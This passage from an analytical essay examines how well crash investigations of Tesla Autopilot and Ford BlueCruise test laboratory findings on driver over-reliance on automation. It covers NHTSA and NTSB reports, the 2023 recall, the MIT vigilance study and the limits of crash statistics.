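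Laboratory research provides very little evidence about this form of over-reliance. Experimenters assigned the road in the simulator and test-track studies, and in Singer and Jenness's study on a Maryland highway, so they could not observe drivers choosing the wrong one. In the Maryland study, a researcher also told participants when to switch the system on. In the month-long Volvo trials, people could choose where to use the system, but the researchers left ordinary roads out of their analysis. Stanton and Marsden had worried in the 1990s that drivers would use automation beyond its design limits, but later experiments mostly tested how drivers coped when it failed.

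Singer and Jenness found that people can miss the rule about roads. Of those who read a guide or watched a video, 97% understood that the car had to be on a limited-access highway before it would steer, compared with only 70% of those who learned from a live demonstration, the training that people found most useful. A driver who misunderstands this rule can't switch on Super Cruise on the wrong road, but could have used Autopilot there for years.

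### From "no defect" to "industry outlier"

NHTSA closed its first Autopilot investigation in January 2017. It had found no "defects in design or performance" and no incidents in which the systems "did not perform as designed". Eight months later, the NTSB concluded that Autopilot's design had contributed to the Williston driver's over-reliance.

These findings are compatible because the agencies asked different questions. Tesla had not designed the car to brake for a crossing truck, so the car was working as designed when it didn't brake. The NTSB also considered what the design allowed the driver to do. An investigation that looks only for malfunctions will almost never find that a design encourages over-reliance, because people over-rely most on systems that usually work.

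By April 2024 NHTSA was asking a question much closer to the NTSB's. It found that Autopilot's controls could lead to "foreseeable driver disengagement" and avoidable crashes. It called Tesla an "industry outlier" for combining a weak check on driver engagement with a system that drivers could use very freely. The agency also criticised the name "Autopilot", saying it might lead people to trust the automation too much, and contrasted it with names that include "assist", "sense" or "team". Abraham and colleagues' survey gives some reason to doubt that "assist" is much clearer.

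NHTSA had far more evidence by then, including hundreds of crashes and its own tests of rival systems. It decided not to simply compare manufacturers' crash counts, because Tesla's cars report many crashes automatically, while most other companies wait for customers to file claims. NHTSA therefore based its judgement that Tesla stood out on how the systems worked and how the crashes happened. This does not establish that Autopilot crashed more often per mile than its rivals.

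Tesla has responded to such criticism by saying that it warns drivers and that they remain responsible. In the Williston crash, it had a strong case if warnings are enough to make a product safe. The ten pages on driver assistance in the car's manual contained 16 warnings, including one to keep hands on the wheel at all times. The driver also chose the road and ignored repeated messages to hold the wheel.

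The main argument against that view is that Tesla could foresee that many people would not follow the warnings. Long before 2015, Bainbridge, Farber and others had explained why people make poor supervisors. After release, Tesla also had data from its own cars. In its 2026 report, the NTSB says warnings and directives have limited effectiveness, and it prefers designs that keep drivers involved.

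Banks, Plant and Stanton's 2018 analysis of the Williston crash, "Driver error or designer error", used the perceptual cycle model, in which people's expectations direct where they look, and what they see then changes their expectations. The model connects the driver's mistake to his earlier experience of the car, which had given him little reason to expect trouble with a crossing truck. If he expected the car to respond, he had less reason to look, and without looking he could not find out that he was wrong.

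The driver could have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Tesla could have made it less likely by restricting the roads where the system could be used or by checking his attention more often. To prevent future crashes, it matters more which of these is easier to change than who deserves the blame, and a manufacturer can change every car with a software update. A jury may reasonably divide the blame, as the one in the Key Largo case did.

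### The recall and later rules

Tesla's December 2023 recall, numbered 23V-838, covered every model it had produced with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made the alerts more prominent, added checks when drivers used Autosteer away from controlled-access highways, and could suspend people who repeatedly failed to show they were paying attention. The update did not confine Autopilot to those highways.

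NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and, the same month, opened a query into whether the recall was adequate. It was concerned about crashes that had happened since the update and about part of the remedy, which owners had to opt in to and could easily reverse. Drivers who find the reminders annoying are the most likely to turn such a safeguard off, and they probably need it most.

NHTSA also opened an investigation into BlueCruise in April 2024, after the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes, and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025. In October 2024 it began investigating Tesla's Full Self-Driving after crashes in glare, fog and other conditions that reduce visibility, and a year later it opened another case over traffic violations such as running red lights. Full Self-Driving is a Level 2 system that also works on city streets, so Tesla has extended supervised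 automation to many more roads, under a name that implies more capability than "Autopilot" did. In its analysis of crashes up to August 2023, NHTSA had separately counted 75 that involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, one of them fatal.

In March 2026 the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require better driver monitoring in all new cars with Level 2 systems. The board said the monitoring should add up short glances away from the road and distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in front of it. It asked Ford to make similar changes and to keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, because Ford let drivers disable it. It also asked the Department of Transportation to write guidelines for Level 2 systems, including maximum speeds. "We cannot take a 'hands off' approach to hands-free driving technology," said the board's chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy,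 in an NTSB news release (2026).

The board had already asked NHTSA in 2020 to develop and require standards for driver monitoring, but by March 2026 the agency was still doing research. The European Union, by contrast, has required systems that detect distraction and warn the driver in new models since 2024, and in all new vehicles since July 2026. The systems must work in manual driving as well as in partial automation.

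### Ford's cars as a test

Critics of Autopilot objected to its name, its steering-wheel sensors and its use on unrestricted roads. Ford's BlueCruise differed on all three, at least in its hands-free mode. The word "Cruise" suggests less automation than "Autopilot", a camera tracked the driver's eyes, and the hands-free mode worked only on mapped highways. Drivers using BlueCruise in San Antonio and Philadelphia still failed to respond to stopped cars, which suggests that Tesla's design was not the main problem.

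The road restriction worked as intended, since nobody drove into a crossing truck. It was less effective at limiting the hands-free mode to easy conditions. The Philadelphia crash happened in a work zone with narrowed lanes and a reduced speed limit, but the driver could still go hands-free at 72 mph. The restriction also did not cover BlueCruise's hands-required mode.

Both crashes also exposed gaps in the camera monitoring, and a stricter system might have helped the San Antonio driver a little. His last alert came eight seconds before impact. Under Euro NCAP's three-second limit, it would have come two to five seconds earlier, around the time the Honda came into clear view. He would have had more time to stop, but he might have glanced up at what looked like a normal road and gone back to his screen.

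Euro NCAP's limit on repeated glances might not have helped. Under that standard, looking at the road for two seconds restarts the count. The records don't rule out that he did this just after his last alert, and his later glances at the screen total only four seconds. The standard would help more with a driver who kept glancing away for half a minute without ever looking at the road for two full seconds.

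The two Ford crashes show that over-reliance can occur despite a modest name, a camera and a restricted road. This supports the more general claim from laboratory research that people supervise reliable automation badly, whoever makes it. The crashes don't show that Ford's safeguards were useless. Nobody investigates the trips on which an alert made a driver look up in time, and the system might have prevented many crashes for each one it failed to prevent.

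Laboratory research was much less informative about how much products would differ, because most experiments used a single simulated or prototype system and mainly compared it with manual driving. The 2021 survey found large differences between the users of three systems. Even within one Volvo model, drivers with different software versions behaved very differently.

These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect of design, because the drivers differed as well as the systems did, but some of the effect is probably real. The NTSB cites work by Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024) on systems that share the steering with the driver. Such systems hold the lane less precisely, and drivers stay more engaged because they can feel the imperfection.

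That result closely resembles one from the 1993 flight simulation, in which people monitored automation better when its reliability varied. Researchers therefore had an early clue that people might supervise a smoother product less well. They could not tell how much this effect would differ between cars, because there were no such cars to compare. An experimenter who wanted to separate the effect of the product from that of its buyers now would have to randomly assign similar drivers to different systems and follow them for months.

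## How far crash reports can test the laboratory's predictions

In every crash under partial automation that it had fully investigated by March 2026, the NTSB attributed the driver's inattention at least partly to over-reliance. These findings match the laboratory's predictions, but such uniform results are a poor test of them unless the investigators' method could also have produced a different answer.

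### How investigators infer over-reliance

Investigators usually begin with a driver who did not respond to a hazard he had time to see. At Williston, the NTSB estimated that time at 10.4 seconds, using a standard highway-engineering method for working out how far drivers can see. In San Antonio, the driver could be compared with another motorist, who had swerved around the same stopped Honda in the same lane moments before the crash, while driving at what she thought was 65 to 70 mph.

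One driver who reacts in time is a weak baseline. In Philadelphia, another driver swerved around the stopped cars just before the Ford arrived, then lost control and hit the barriers on both sides of the road, so even someone who noticed the hazard had trouble dealing with it.

A missing response is also weak evidence of why the driver failed. Hands-off time is more specific, because a driver who is steering can't keep his hands off the wheel for minutes. But it varied greatly between crashes that led to the same finding. The Williston car detected hands on the wheel for about 1% of the time Autopilot was on. *Understanding Misuse of Partially Automated Vehicles*, a critique of the NTSB's report by Britain's Chartered Institute of Ergonomics and Human Factors, reports that the Mountain View driver's hands were off the wheel for only about a third of the time Autopilot was on. In the San Antonio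 crash, Ford allowed hands-free driving, so having no hands on the wheel was not evidence of misuse.

The board has used evidence about drivers' knowledge inconsistently. In 2017 it cited research showing that drivers do not fully understand these systems to help explain why they supervise them badly. In 2026 it treated the San Antonio driver's good understanding of BlueCruise as a sign that he had over-relied on it, presumably because he knew he had to watch the road and didn't. In Philadelphia, investigators could not find out how familiar the driver was with the system but still found over-reliance. Evidence of what a driver knew therefore does little to support a finding of over-reliance, since the same finding can accompany poor understanding, good understanding or no information about the driver's knowledge.

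The San Antonio analysis also rules out the driver's experience with his car as a factor in the crash. The board seems to have meant that he was not a confused beginner. CIEHF objects to the same reasoning in the Mountain View case, arguing that the driver may have trusted Autopilot too much because he was used to it. Experience can teach a driver to operate a system and also make him careless with it, so investigators need to ask about both effects.

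### Ordinary distraction

A distracted driver might have looked away in any car. To show over-reliance, investigators need some reason to think that he looked away, or looked away for longer, because the car was driving. Some of their evidence is more useful than the rest for distinguishing over-reliance from ordinary distraction.

| Evidence | Could a distracted driver steering by hand leave the same evidence? |
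|---|---|
| No braking or steering before impact | Yes, if he never looks up |
| A phone in use | Yes |
| Eyes on the road for only one second in five | Only briefly, before the car drifts |
| Hands off the wheel for minutes | No, the car would leave its lane |

Even the last row shows only that the driver was using the automation to do something he could not do without it. He may still have been watching the road.

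CIEHF questions whether "distraction" is the right word for the Mountain View driver. The word implies that something draws a person away from a main task, but a driver who has handed the steering over to the car and is playing a game may no longer regard driving as his main task. The institute prefers "inattention", meaning too little attention to what safe driving requires. The distinction matters in practice because NHTSA's guidelines for in-car displays, which allow glances of up to two seconds and a total of 12 seconds for a task, suit only someone who still treats driving as the main task.

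The most direct test would compare the same driver with the automation on and off, but investigators rarely have records of both. They could also compare drivers who crashed while using automation with drivers who crashed while driving manually. In NHTSA's Autopilot cases, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, but the agency did not publish the corresponding figure for people who hit something while driving manually. If that figure were also about 80%, late braking would be typical of crashes with or without automation, and would not by itself be evidence of over-reliance.

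### Where the board used the experiments

The NTSB relied partly on laboratory research to interpret the crashes. Its Williston report states that people are poor at monitoring automation and cites four works, including the 1993 flight-simulation experiment. The 2026 report cites that experiment again, along with two other works, and states that decades of research have "conclusively shown" that people have significant limitations in maintaining attention. That claim is stronger than the 1993 result, because participants in that experiment monitored the automation very well when they had nothing else to do.

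The agreement between the laboratory experiments and the crash reports is therefore partly circular. Investigators expect over-reliance because of the experiments, so they interpret a driver's failure to respond as over-reliance. Researchers can then cite that finding as confirmation of the experiments, even though it is not independent of them.

The circularity affects the label "over-reliance" much more than the behaviour itself, because investigators did not need the theory to make their measurements. The sight line at Williston depends on the shape of the road, and BlueCruise's camera recorded the San Antonio driver's gaze without any assumption about why he was looking at the screen. These measurements could also have contradicted the experiments. The hazards in NHTSA's cases might nearly all have appeared less than two seconds before impact, or the logs might have shown drivers braking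 hard from three seconds before impact and still failing to stop. Instead, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes that the agency could time.

It can also affect what investigators look for. In Philadelphia, the board had good reasons to doubt the log that placed the driver's gaze on the windshield, since she seemed to be holding a phone where it could cause the camera to misread her gaze. But on the Swedish test track, sober people without phones drove into an obstacle they were watching. Investigators who started with that result might have given more weight to the possibility that she was looking at the road.

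### Moray and Inagaki's objection

In one of the four works that the NTSB cited in 2017, Moray and Inagaki (2000) argued that a person who misses a failure has not shown complacency unless he was also checking less often than he should have been. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article about the use of the term in safety investigations, quotes their objection that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator".

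Suppose an operator watches ten dials, looking at each for one second in turn. If a fault shows for only five seconds before it does damage, he will miss about half of the faults, even though he never stops checking. He can check one dial more often only by checking the others less. He needs fewer dials or a louder alarm, but an investigator who saw only the missed fault might call him complacent.

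To apply this standard, researchers must work out the best possible rate of checking, which is difficult. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempted it for a flight simulation in which one of several tasks was automated. The model assigned a penalty to each way of dividing attention. Under the model, people should check the automated task equally often however reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied it to data from earlier experiments, people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored in a way that incurred a higher penalty. This answers part of Moray and Inagaki's objection, at least for the laboratory, but the result depends on the penalties the modellers chose.

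Drivers are easier to judge than the operator with ten dials, because most of what they need to watch is in one direction. In 19 of NHTSA's cases the hazard was in plain view for ten seconds, and it is hard to defend any rate of checking low enough to miss it. The objection carries more weight in the eight cases where the hazard was visible for less than two seconds, because a driver can spend that long checking a mirror.

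Counting checks is not enough either, since the San Antonio driver checked the road repeatedly but too briefly to take much in. Investigators could not establish how often the Williston driver checked, because they had no gaze record. Moray and Inagaki's paper can support the NTSB's general point that monitoring is hard and still weaken its conclusion about the Williston driver.

### The trips on which drivers caught the failure

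Crash files leave out drivers who notice that the car isn't slowing and brake in time. We know about the Mountain View driver's earlier corrections only because he later died at the same place. Because of this selection, crash files are almost useless for estimating how many drivers are inattentive.

Suppose attentive drivers miss one automation failure in 1,000 and inattentive drivers miss half. If drivers are inattentive 5% of the time, about 96% of the crashes will involve an inattentive driver. If they are inattentive 50% of the time, the figure will be 99.8%. The two sets of crash reports would look nearly identical, except that the second would contain almost ten times as many crashes. Investigators would need to know how many failures had occurred to interpret that difference.

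The largest attempt to study the trips missing from crash reports was *Human Side of Tesla Autopilot*, a 2019 paper by Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It used video and vehicle data from drivers who travelled 34.8% of their miles on Autopilot. The researchers examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations". Several people reviewed each situation until they agreed on whether the driver had responded in time, and they judged that the driver had done so in every case.

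Rei reports in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, that drivers acted before the problem developed in 90.6% of the situations and reacted quickly in another 4.5%. The rest were classed as "other". Fridman and colleagues concluded that these drivers maintained "functional vigilance", which includes choosing sensibly when to supervise the car and when to drive it. This usefully extends the laboratory's idea of vigilance, because owners, unlike most participants in experiments, can switch the automation off before a difficult stretch.

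But the study's sample is also selective. Like MIT's early results, it covers only situations that ended with Autopilot off, and it includes no crashes. Because crash files cover failures to intervene and this sample covers almost entirely successful interventions, neither can show what share of automation failures drivers catch.

Even taken at face value, zero misses in 8,729 tricky situations is compatible with a true miss rate of up to about one in 2,900. The drivers covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot, so they met a tricky situation roughly every 13 miles. At the upper limit, they would miss one about every 37,500 miles. That is one every three years for someone who drives 12,500 miles a year on Autopilot, which is not very reassuring if some of those situations could be fatal.

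The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High "Functional Vigilance" Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats* raised further doubts about the study's participants. People who borrowed a car from the university had passed criminal and driving record checks and received more training than a typical buyer. The owners included people recruited through online forums, some of whom may have wanted Tesla to look good. Edward Niedermeyer, who wrote the article, disclosed that Fridman had blocked him on Twitter and that this had affected his view of the work, but the concerns about recruitment still apply.

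Fridman and colleagues acknowledged several limits, including that Autopilot's imperfections might have helped keep drivers vigilant by making its weaknesses familiar. If so, their result agrees better with the 1993 experiment than it first seems to, since people in that experiment also monitored better when the automation's reliability varied. The result would also be a poor guide to how people would supervise a later, smoother version of Autopilot.

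### De Winter and Hancock

Researchers have also disagreed about whether their field overemphasizes automation's failures. In *Some pitfalls in the promises of automated and autonomous vehicles*, Hancock (2019) described people as "magnificently disqualified" for supervising automation. De Winter, who had led the 2014 review of automated-driving experiments, replied the same year that this familiar account was exaggerated, though he admitted he had used it himself.

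His main argument was that a manual driver who fails to see a stopped car in his path hits it, while a driver supervising automation hits it only if the automation fails too. Let *m* be the chance that a manual driver misses a hazard, *a* the chance that a supervising driver misses it, and *f* the chance that the automation cannot handle it. The chance of a crash is *m* in manual driving and *f* × *a* with automation. If the automation handles nine hazards out of ten, a supervising driver could be five times as likely as a manual driver to miss a hazard and still crash half as often.

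This is correct and shows that over-reliance could be common in a car that is safer overall. But *f* depends on the hazard. Ford did not expect its systems to brake for a stopped car at night and at highway speed, so for that hazard *f* is close to 1, and almost any increase in inattention leads to more crashes. The formula also leaves out hazards that the automation creates. At Mountain View, the automation steered toward the barrier, which a driver steering by hand would have had no reason to do.

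De Winter also objected to the evidence for poor vigilance. In Mackworth's original test, people watched a pointer move around a plain dial in 100 small steps and had to notice when it jumped two steps at once. They could miss the jump by blinking. Loeb and Binford (1963) had people listen to a hiss for 100 minutes and detect brief increases in its loudness. They missed about 70% of the 0.6-decibel increases but only about 1% of the 2.1-decibel ones. People can evidently keep detecting a clear signal for a long time.

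A fire truck with its lights flashing is also a clear signal, so this objection counts against the idea that the Culver City driver simply lost vigilance, but not against the other explanations. A listener can hear a sound whichever way he is facing. A driver has to be looking at the road to see a truck, and then has to decide that his own car won't stop, and Mackworth's test covered neither step.

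De Winter feared that overstating the dangers would slow a technology that might prevent some of the 1.2 million road deaths a year. Hancock thought people would not weigh the benefits so coolly, and that a slight overall improvement would be little comfort to a victim's family. In a rejoinder, Hancock wrote that he and his critics mostly agreed and that their field's real difficulty was influencing anyone outside it. He had sent the exchange to Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, and had received no reply by the time of publication.

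The dispute resumed when de Winter and Eisma (2024), in *Ergonomics & Human factors*, argued that Tesla had ignored the research on automation "with no indication of a significant increase in fatal accidents". A reply, *Human factors and ergonomics a vital profession for today and the future* (2025), objected that this ignored NHTSA's recalls. The objection only partly answers the claim, because NHTSA established that many Autopilot crashes followed a pattern that attentive drivers could have avoided, but did not show that fatal crashes had increased. However, the lack of any sign of an increase means little if nobody has collected the data needed to detect one.

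### Counting crashes without counting miles

Since July 2021, NHTSA has required manufacturers to report certain crashes in which partial automation was on in the 30 seconds before impact, such as those involving a death, an airbag deployment or someone being taken to hospital. Tesla had reported 2,439 by the end of 2025, about 85% of the total. The next two manufacturers had reported 99 and 60. Ford had submitted 35, though NHTSA apparently decided that some of these did not need reporting, and none of the others had reported more than 31 by the NTSB's count.

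Tesla's share of crash reports mainly reflects how it learns about crashes. Its cars send data over the mobile network, and 83% of its reports came from that data. Ford's system does not transmit whether an airbag has fired. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later when the NTSB asked about it. Other manufacturers also have many cars with lane centring on the road. Among 2023 models from nine large companies other than Tesla, 54% had it. The NTSB concluded that the reports probably miss many crashes.

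The 30-second rule also makes cases of over-reliance hard to count. The total can include crashes in which the driver had taken back control 20 seconds earlier, or was watching the road when another car hit theirs.

Tesla bases its safety claims on crash rates per mile, which account for how far the cars were driven. But these rates typically count only crashes in which an airbag or a similar device fired, and NHTSA found Autopilot crashes for which the cars had sent Tesla no data. Since only 18% of police-reported crashes involve an airbag, a rate based on airbags would be about five and a half times lower than a rate based on police reports, even for identical cars and drivers.

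Comparing Tesla's crash rates with and without Autopilot avoids that mismatch but introduces another, because people use Autopilot more on some roads than others. Suppose that cars crash once per million miles on highways and three times per million on other roads, whether or not Autopilot is on. If 90% of Autopilot miles but only 30% of manual miles are on highways, the overall rates will be 1.2 with Autopilot and 2.4 without it, so Autopilot will seem to halve the risk even though it has no effect.

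In 2017 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require manufacturers to report how many miles their cars travel with partial automation on. NHTSA never imposed the requirement, and in 2026 the board closed the request as unmet. The board's new recommendations on crash notification and data recording would improve the crash records but would not supply the mileage.

Cicchino (2024), working for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared cars with partial automation to the same or similar models with only crash-avoidance features such as emergency braking. The cars were Nissan Rogues from 2017 to 2019 and BMWs from 2013 to 2017. According to the NTSB's summary of the study, partial automation brought no further reduction in crashes after allowing for factors such as headlight quality and visibility, so it seemed to be more a convenience than a safety feature.

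This is better evidence than Tesla's rates because the cars in each comparison were similar. But owners of an equipped car may seldom use the system. If they used it for a tenth of their miles, with average crash risk on those miles, halving that risk would cut their total crashes by only 5%. A study could easily miss a change of that size in either direction. The result therefore doesn't support the claim that partial automation makes these cars safer, or show that over-reliance makes them more dangerous. It also covers older systems from two companies, neither of them Tesla or Ford.

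### Which comparisons hold up

Crash records can show whether something predicted in a laboratory happens on the road, because one well-documented case is enough. They can also show the order of events. At Delray Beach, the driver switched on Autopilot ten seconds before the impact, which is evidence against a gradual decline in vigilance during that trip. That inference doesn't depend on how many other trips ended safely.

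The circumstances of the crashes also match the laboratory's predictions fairly well. Stopped and crossing vehicles appear repeatedly in the crash reports, as Nilsson's experiment with a stationary queue would suggest, but this is partly because the cars are bad at detecting them. Drivers may be just as inattentive behind moving traffic, where the car brakes for them and their inattention goes unnoticed.

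Evidence about the mechanism depends on what the car recorded. The gaze log from San Antonio is good evidence that the driver did not watch the Honda steadily while waiting for his car to brake. The vehicle data from Williston cannot rule out that the driver there watched the truck in this way. The San Antonio crash is therefore a better test of the experiments, although the board's findings on the two crashes were similar.

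The crash files and reporting totals cannot show how common over-reliance is among drivers or how much it changes the overall number of crashes. An overall reduction in crashes would not refute the experiments, since most of them tested what people do when the automation fails and did not count the crashes it prevents.
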